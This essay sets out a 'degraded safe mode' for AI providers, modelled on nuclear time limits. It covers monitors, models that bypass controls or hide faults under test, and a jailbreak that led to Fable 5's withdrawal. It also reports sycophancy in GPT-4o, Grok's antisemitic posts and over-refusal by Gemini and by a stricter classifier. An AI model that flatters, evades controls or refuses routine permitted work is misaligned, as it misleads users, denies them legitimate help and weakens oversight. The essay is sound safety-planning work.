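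Plant owners think the default rule forces shutdowns too quickly. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Revise LCO 3.0.3* (2021), a draft proposal from an industry group, counted 52 immediate shutdowns required by the specifications in roughly 1,000 reactor-years. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under the default rule, which suggests that the problem can often be fixed quickly. The draft argues that a rapid shutdown strains equipment and that people make more mistakes under time pressure. It would allow up to 24 hours before a shutdown in some unplanned cases, if the operator assesses and manages the risk. The NRC's own guidance accepts that moving between full power and shutdown can add risk.

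The owners lose money whenever a reactor stops, but their argument also applies to AI to some extent, since moving agents to another model can duplicate payments or lose instructions. How well it applies depends on what has failed. Most of the equipment in question is on standby, and its failure doesn't disturb a reactor that is running steadily, whereas a misaligned agent could do further harm every minute. A provider can therefore allow more time to repair a broken safeguard than to investigate a model that has misbehaved.

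### Calculating the allowed time

Some plants may calculate a longer deadline instead of using the fixed one. NEI, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, drafted guidelines for this "risk-informed completion time". The basic idea is to let a fault continue until the extra risk it has caused reaches a limit:

$$\text{allowed time} = \frac{\text{risk limit}}{\text{added risk per unit time}}$$

The usual measure is the probability of reactor core damage. The NRC's *0609 App K* (2026), a manual for inspectors, uses a version that accounts for how long the plant was in the riskier state. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CRM Tutorial* (2026) compares such measures to tanks that fill up over time. In one example, a plant reaches a yellow warning level if its added risk would total one in a million within seven days.

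Suppose the limit is one in a million, and a broken pump raises the probability of core damage from 2 in 100,000 a year to 6 in 100,000. The added risk is 4 in 100,000 a year, so the allowed time is

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.00004 \text{ per year}} = 0.025 \text{ years} \approx 9 \text{ days}$$

By day four, the plant has used 44% of its allowance for accumulated risk. If a second fault then raises the added risk to 20 in 100,000 a year, the plant uses the rest five times as fast, which leaves the operator about one more day. The plant must recalculate the time remaining within 12 hours of such a change, or sooner if the required action has a shorter deadline.

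The formula gives a very long deadline when the added risk is very small. An added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would allow 36 days, but the specifications cap the calculated time at 30. The cap prevents a plant from running indefinitely with a fault that appears harmless in a model of the plant.

Before a plant can use this method, the Technical Specifications Task Force's *TSTF-505 Model Application* requires it to describe how experts have reviewed its risk model and to show that its total risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The plant can't use the method for a fault that leaves too little working equipment to perform the safety function.

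In comments on a 2005 draft of the guidelines, NRC staff said that if nobody can establish whether similar components share a fault, the calculation must allow for a higher chance that those components will fail too. Likewise, when a model's fault is unexplained, a fallback model from the same family should be treated as more likely to fail.

### Discretion in an emergency

Following the rules can occasionally be more dangerous than departing from them. A US regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a nuclear operator take reasonable action that departs from the specifications in an emergency, if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and there is no apparent way to give equivalent protection within the rules. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the action, and the plant must report it to the NRC within an hour.

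An AI provider could need a similar exception. Suppose its rules require it to switch off all agentic functions, but a hospital's agent is adjusting the drug doses of 40 patients and the nurses need two hours to take over. Stopping the agent at once might be worse than letting it continue under close watch. A named senior person could let it run for those two hours, record the reason and inform the regulator and the hospital.

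The exception in the nuclear rule is also narrow, covering danger to the public but not lost revenue. Likewise, a large customer's threat to leave should not be a reason for an AI company to keep a suspect model running. Staff should not need the same permission to restrict a service further than the rules require, because a wrongly restricted service is usually easier to put right than an attack or a leak.

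### A draft table for AI

The table shows what such rules might look like. The time limit is how long the provider may stay at each level of restriction before it must restore service or take the next step.

| Condition | Restriction | Time limit | Evidence needed to restore service | Next step if time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two independent monitors fails | Human sign-off for all consequential actions | 3 days | The monitor catches planted cases at its usual rate | Agentic functions off |
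| Approvers miss too many planted harmful actions | That type of action off | 10 days | Approvers pass two rehearsals | Remove the function until its designers find a safer way to run it |
| The model tries to bypass a control, and nobody knows why | Agentic functions off at once | 24 hours | Cause found and fixed; no repeat in new tests | Fallback model for all traffic |
| Several customers report the same serious misbehaviour | Fallback model for all traffic, without agentic functions | 10 days | As above, and outside testers agree | Retire the suspect model |
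| The fallback model shows the same fault | An older, unrelated model gives answers only | 3 days | A tested fallback without the fault | Shut down all but essential services |
| Anything serious that is not listed | Agentic functions off within 15 minutes; fallback model as soon as servers are ready | 3 days | Cause found, and a new entry written for it | Shut down all but essential services |

The exact times are guesses, but their order is not. A failed monitor gets three days because the model may be behaving well and people can watch it in the meantime. An attempt to bypass a control gets one day because it is direct evidence against the model. The last row serves the same purpose as the reactor's default rule.

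When time runs out, the service becomes more restricted. If restrictions instead expired automatically, as many temporary rules do, the suspect model would return to full strength after an investigation that found nothing. If two rows apply together, the provider should follow the stricter one and keep both time limits running. It should also limit the total days per year that it spends in any row, so that repeated short repairs can't turn the mode into normal service.

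The provider has to run the suspect model again to collect the evidence needed to leave the mode. It can run the model only for tests, using copies of real requests and simulated tools, much as a reactor operator restarts a reactor only for testing. Because the model may recognise the tests, the conditions for leaving in the table also include identifying a cause. The provider can then restore service in stages, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident.

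Deadlines can tempt people to announce a cause too early, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on the product should judge the evidence. A provider may also hesitate to enter the mode if it fears that each entry will be taken as an admission of fault. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensible answer to a similar problem in Europe's code of practice for large AI models, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

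### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a timed rule of this kind in August 2026. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams with a top-priority alert. If they can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune describes the requirement a little more strongly, as an immediate pause of the training run or evaluation.

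The rule's main strength is that its default is to pause unless someone shows, before the time runs out, that the alert is false. Before the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff saw an alert and decided that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, they could not continue just because the risk seemed tolerable.

Half an hour is still a long time for software. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 360 actions before the teams receive the alert and another 360 while they deliberate. Where a pause would disrupt little, as in most tests, it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI may want to avoid stopping expensive training runs for every false alarm, which is reasonable if there are many. It could partly address that concern by cutting network access during the 30 minutes and letting the rest of the run continue.

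The rule covers much less than a degraded safe mode would. OpenAI requires the monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, and since 7 August also whenever Astra runs with tools. The published rule sets an entry condition and a deadline, but not what evidence would end a pause or what happens if a pause goes on for a long time. A customer running an agent in a hospital would want to know both.

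### Missing failure rates and parts

The comparison with aircraft and reactors fails in two main ways. First, engineers have records of how often pumps break, but no one has comparable records for serious misalignment, and the records that do exist soon go out of date because companies replace their models every few months.

A good record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. If a disaster has probability $p$ in any year, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. An observer therefore needs about $3/p$ years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly probability is below $p$. For the nuclear threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, that is 30,000 years. Running 30,000 copies of a model for one year would not be equivalent, because they share the same weights and might all behave well until the same rare situation arises.

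The time the formula allows depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose customers' agents propose 10,000 consequential actions an hour, one of which is harmful, and approvers catch 70% of harmful actions. On average, 0.3 harmful actions an hour get through, so a provider that will tolerate three in total can stay in that state for 10 hours. If approvers catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit falls to about 3.5 hours. If harmful actions are also 10 times as common as the provider thought, it falls to about 21 minutes. Providers can measure the catch rate in rehearsals, but nobody knows how often a model that has just misbehaved in a new way will do so again.

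The second gap is that a model has no parts list. A mechanic can point to the heater and the relay, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and nobody can label one group of them "honesty" and remove it for repair. A provider can list what surrounds the model, such as its tools, monitors, approvers, fallback models and flags, and these make up most of the table above. The table works well when one of them breaks, but much less well when the fault is in the model.

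Unlike a relay, a model can also change its behaviour when it is inspected. If it behaves well because it recognises a test, a rule that restores service after 10 clean days may reward it for hiding the problem. This is a reason to require a known cause for any misbehaviour that looks deliberate before restoring service, and to retire the model if nobody can find one.

The procedure does carry over. People choose the restrictions while they are calm, a time limit forces a decision, a default response covers problems the rules don't list, and someone other than the owner checks the rules. None of this requires a known failure rate. Without one, a provider only needs to treat its first time limits as provisional and adjust them after each rehearsal.

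### Company frameworks and legal powers

Most large AI developers already have rules about when to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These conditions mostly concern a model that becomes dangerously capable before the company has adequate safeguards. A provider could have such a policy and still have no plan for a model that passed its tests, went into service and then misbehaved.

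The policies have had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow work on Astra in August 2026 because the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. But companies can also change their policies. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, then weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

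California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer put a table like the one above into its framework, the law would give the state a basis for holding the company to it. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but allows 72 hours for reports. Zhang and colleagues describe both as transparency laws, and neither specifies what a company's restrictions must be.

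The European Union can go further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore order much of what a degraded safe mode does. But the Act doesn't require providers to keep a tested fallback model ready, so an order to withdraw a model could leave customers without a replacement.

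An order would also probably come too late to help in the first hours. Article 93 ties some risk-reduction measures to an evaluation of the model, and the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it acts. Under the code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. By then an agent could have finished whatever it was doing. The provider therefore has to take the first steps itself, and the Commission's powers are more useful for keeping a reluctant company in the mode than for putting it there.

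In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines for AI emergencies. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider the country's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, and recommend that regulators require developers to commit to safety measures in advance.

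The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers stepped up their work on the AI Kill Switch Act in August, after Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving their models. Even that bill would leave switching to a backup optional unless the government chose to require it. The FAA's approach to airlines would be stronger, because a regulator would have to approve each AI provider's rules before the provider could rely on them.

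## Emergency restrictions on chatbots and models since 2023

AI companies have had to restrict popular products at short notice, without regulator-approved rules. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI each did so between 2023 and 2025 because a chatbot was behaving badly. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models because officials feared people would misuse them.

### Bing Chat's turn limits

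Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. Within days, it had given some of them strange replies. *Bing Unbound* recounts that the chatbot claimed to a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and insisted that he and his wife did not love each other.

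Microsoft traced the problem to long conversations, reporting in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that after 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in an unintended tone. It suggested that a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's questions. Both problems tend to grow as a chat goes on, because a chatbot normally receives the conversation so far as input each time it replies. If an exchange turned hostile ten questions ago, that text is still in the input, including the model's own hostile replies.

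On 17 February, about a week and a half after the launch, Microsoft limited Bing chat users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier text. Microsoft kept the same model running, and people could still search the web, although ordinary searches at first counted toward the chat limits.

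Microsoft reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and told Fortune (2023) that 90% had fewer than 15. These figures don't show how many conversations ran past the limit of five turns, or ten messages. But the limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had noticed trouble, so it must have cut off many harmless chats.

Users objected on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Within a week, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*, cited requests for longer chats and said the company was still working out how to bring them back responsibly, but did not announce a fix. One extra turn carried little risk, and Microsoft was more cautious about further increases. It reached 30 turns per session and 300 per day on 1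 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images, including pictures of people. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's account of what went wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world might ask for a picture of football players, for example. But the tuning did not account for prompts where a range made no sense, such as those about particular historical settings. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

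Gemini's inaccurate pictures went viral about three weeks after the launch, and Google paused all images of people that Thursday, 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The rest of the app kept working. The pause was broader than the fault, since it also blocked requests such as a picture of someone walking a dog.

Google promised to test the feature extensively before switching it back on. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai also promised structural changes and better launch processes. Google began letting users generate images of people again at the end of August, starting with paying users, so the restriction lasted about six months.

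### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and feedback, staff were sure something was wrong. Late that night, they removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began to move everyone back to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

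The update had passed OpenAI's tests partly because some of them favored flattery. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI then tried the finished model on a small number of users, who liked it, but a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in such a test.

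None of the other tests measured sycophancy, and those that could block a launch on safety grounds mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement.

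Of the five cases, this is the closest to a planned switch to a fallback model. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, and users lost only the update, which was also meant to improve memory and add newer data. The previous version was closely related to the faulty one, but using it was acceptable because OpenAI knew the update had introduced the fault. The change to the system prompt was a useful stopgap for flattery, but it would be a poor way to control a model that might ignore its instructions.

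### Grok's posts on X

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, according to the xAI statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reproduces. The instructions led Grok to draw on users' posts even when they were extremist, and it began to praise Hitler and repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories.

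The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok on X. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to Grok privately. xAI credited X's users with helping it find the problem quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI also had to delete posts Grok had already published, and that the company said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posted.

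On 9 July, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The company's investigation later found the old instructions, which suggests that a provider should not lift a restriction based on its first explanation. xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new system prompt.

xAI had published an earlier prompt after a similar episode in May, when Grok kept bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed the May episode on an unauthorised change to the prompt. Publishing the prompt did not prevent the July fault, which came from forgotten code, much as Knight Capital's losses had.

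### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The trigger in 2026 was officials' fear that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Nobody accused either model of pursuing its own aims.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Its relations with the government were already poor after a dispute over military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a dispute over an earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more.

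Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of Fable 5's release and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and then with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative, as the government had asked it for feedback on the model, according to an unnamed source quoted by Politico (Fortune, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

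Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware. A source close to Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other models too.

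The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that particular exports need a licence. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a violation could bring criminal and civil penalties.

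The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic posted a notice at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS, which resells the models, told its customers at 9:26 p.m. that it was revoking access in every region, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

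### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government's case rested on what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so bypassing the safeguards could give the public a dangerous tool. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. Another official told Politico that export controls were a "last resort", according to IAPP.

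Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic said the evidence it had seen was a request to read some code and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

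The published evidence on the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic. Weaker models reproduced the demonstration, and Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the company's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic says government testers later agreed that both the original safeguards and their replacements were extremely strong. The government's wider worry was more reasonable. One narrow hole doesn't prove that there are larger ones, but with a model this capable, officials had some reason to want the hole closed before anyone knew whether larger ones existed.

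### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026), which had added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant three days earlier, suspended the model the same day and pointed customers to the remaining Claude models. Other software was slower to adapt. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that the web company Netlify was reporting failed requests to Fable 5 seven and a half hours after Anthropic's notice.

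The trusted organisations using Mythos 5 lost a tool they had been using to find and repair security holes. This loss had little to do with the jailbreak, since bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing that Mythos 5 did not already offer. Anthropic's many foreign-born employees also lost access to both models.

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and that the policy would not bind attackers. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) questioned this new use of export-control powers in a letter on 18 June. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

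On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, errors also affected several of the remaining Claude models. Nobody has shown that Fable 5's withdrawal caused them. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) described the month as a test of users' tolerance.

Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington by 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without agreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence rules or the list, according to Axios' *Commerce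 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day. Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests went to Opus 4.8.

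*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Others objected to new usage limits. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and would soon have to pay extra to use it at all. Anthropic extended subscribers' access to 12 July. The limits concerned price and capacity rather than safety, but customers probably saw them as part of the same loss of service.

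Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on the ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic would start to deploy countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A scale like this might have settled much of the argument on 12 June, when the two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak mattered at all.

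### How quickly the companies acted

The table measures times from the release of the product or update.

| Case | Problem noticed | Restriction began | Restricted | Still available | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat: strange replies in long chats | Within a week | About 10 days | Length and number of chats | Short chats, web search | Limits raised within a week, then in steps |
| Gemini: inaccurate images and refusals | About 3 weeks | Same week | Images of people | Rest of the app | Gradual return after 6 months |
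| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 3 days | Same night; rollback complete after about 5 days | The update | Previous version | OpenAI kept the previous version |
| Grok: antisemitic posts | Within 16 hours | 16 hours | Public replies on X | Private chat | Old code removed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: feared misuse | Within 2 days | 3 days | Both models, for everyone | Other Claude models | Fable 5 back after 19 days, with a stricter classifier |

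Companies usually acted within hours or a day of deciding to. Most of the delay came before the decision, while people were noticing the problem or arguing about it. Anthropic complied with the order in under five hours, but by then a day had passed since Amazon warned the White House. Even five hours would be slow if the problem were a misaligned agent.

People outside the companies helped expose all of these problems. Reporters published Bing's replies, Gemini's pictures went viral and Amazon tested Fable 5. The faults were easy to see, and Grok's output was public from the start. An agent that quietly put security holes into customers' code would give outsiders much less to notice, so these times are probably optimistic for serious misalignment.

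### What customers lost

A company could limit the damage to customers only with options it had already built into its product. xAI could turn off Grok's public responses and leave private chat running because these were separate services. Google could turn off the generation of images of people, but apparently had no quick way to block only the prompts that caused problems. OpenAI had an earlier working version ready to restore.

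Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so a rule about foreigners led to a ban for everyone. The government could readmit Mythos 5's users first because they were organisations that Anthropic and officials could identify by name. A provider that had verified its essential customers in advance could also restore their service early, once it had ruled out misalignment.

None of the companies used all the controls that make up a degraded safe mode. Microsoft's turn limits came closest to a reasoning cap, since both limit how much text can build up. No company is known to have kept a risky function running by requiring a person to approve each action. Such approval would have made little sense for most of these products, because the harm was in what they wrote. The cases are therefore useful evidence about switching off models and functions, but they provide almost no evidence about human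 sign-off.

### Pressure to lift restrictions early

Pressure to ease restrictions can come from users, investors or the company's own ambitions. Microsoft began to loosen Bing's limits within days because users wanted longer chats. Anthropic had more at stake, since it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to list its shares. Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order could put investors off. Anthropic could still be right about the jailbreak, but a company in that position is poorly placed to decide alone when a restriction should end.

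In Anthropic's case, the government made that decision, and it required a new classifier first. But an outside authority can have its own motives. Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, and Bove points out that hostility from the administration could obstruct the company's share listing. If a regulator can end a restriction without publishing its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or settled its dispute with the regulator.

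Gemini's pause lasted longest and was one of the narrowest. Most of the app still worked, so Google could wait for a better version. Losing Fable 5 completely was much harder on Anthropic and its customers, and they campaigned for its return from the first weekend. Five cases with such different causes aren't enough to prove that narrow restrictions last longer, but a provider would probably find it easier to resist pressure to lift a restriction if customers could keep doing most of their work.

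Restrictions can also partly continue after they officially end. By September 2026, Fable 5 had been back for more than two months, but Anthropic was still telling users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work, even for routine, permitted tasks.

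## How much useful capability the mode keeps

Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 could still get answers, documents and code from a somewhat weaker model. A degraded safe mode would also have switched off most of their agents. How much a customer loses depends on what they use AI for, how much worse the fallback model is at that work, and how much of the work can continue when people must approve consequential actions.

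### Newer models compared with older ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The table compares Fable 5 with the best models from earlier dates and with Opus 4.8.

| Model | Release | Score | Points below Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 4.8 |
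| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 7.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 32.5 |

The best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If that pace has continued, today's best models are about 7 points ahead of those from six months ago, 14 ahead of those from a year ago and 28 ahead of those from two years ago. The two-year gap in the table is larger because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before reasoning models.

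A fallback model's age is only a rough guide to how much capability is lost. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 12 days before Fable 5, but the gap between them equals about four months of progress. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 156.2, roughly level with the best model of the previous December. A provider that falls back to a weaker current model may therefore lose no more capability than one that falls back to a flagship from half a year earlier.

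Customers can't work out from an index score how much work they will lose, because the scale has no natural zero. GPT-5.2 Pro's score is 95% of Fable 5's, but that doesn't mean it is 95% as useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a more concrete measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

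If Mythos Preview was at about that limit, the horizon had grown sevenfold in nine months. At that pace, a model six months older than the best one would have a little over a quarter of its horizon, a year-old model less than a tenth, and a two-year-old model less than a hundredth. These figures are rough extrapolations. METR (2026) uses only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work.

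With a shorter horizon, customers would mainly lose long jobs. Some large jobs would still be possible because they consist of many short ones. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so an older model could still work through them. Repairing a complicated system doesn't divide neatly into short tasks, because each fix reveals new problems.

For office work, the best-known test is GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors and compared models' work with that of professionals, who needed an average of seven hours per task. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now compares models with each other on these tasks and gives them Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, and Opus 5, released in July,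 was fifteenth with 1,730. A gap of 136 points means that judges should prefer the work of Opus 5 about 31% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{136/400}} \approx 0.31$$

None of the top 15 was older than Opus 5, so a model from six months, a year or two years ago would win even less often. But a model that loses the comparison can still be useful, since a manager may find the second-best budget perfectly usable.

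Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. The models in Artificial Analysis' test can also run commands and browse the web, so their ratings don't measure how well a fallback model would do without those tools.

### What people use AI for

Most individual users want advice, information or help with writing. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, practical guidance made up 29% of use, seeking information 24% and writing 24%, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that these were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026, although making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. At work, people were more than twice as likely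 as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task.

Anthropic (2026) found a similar mix in the June edition of its Economic Index, which covers chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

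Many chat and Cowork users would hardly notice the loss of the best model. Only 10% of their conversations ran on Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, compared with 54% of sessions in Claude Code.

The agentic share of AI use varies widely between groups. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, which it treated as the agentic product. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of all individual users' output tokens. Its share was 63.3% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. These shares only approximate agentic use, because 21.9% of ChatGPT turns also called a tool, such as web browsing, and some Codex sessions were only conversations.

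Token counts overstate the importance of agents because long tasks produce a lot of text. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* points out that a short answer can be highly valuable and a long one may add little. It also reports that coding and operating computer systems account for nearly 75% of the messages businesses send to agents, so the mode would affect software teams most.

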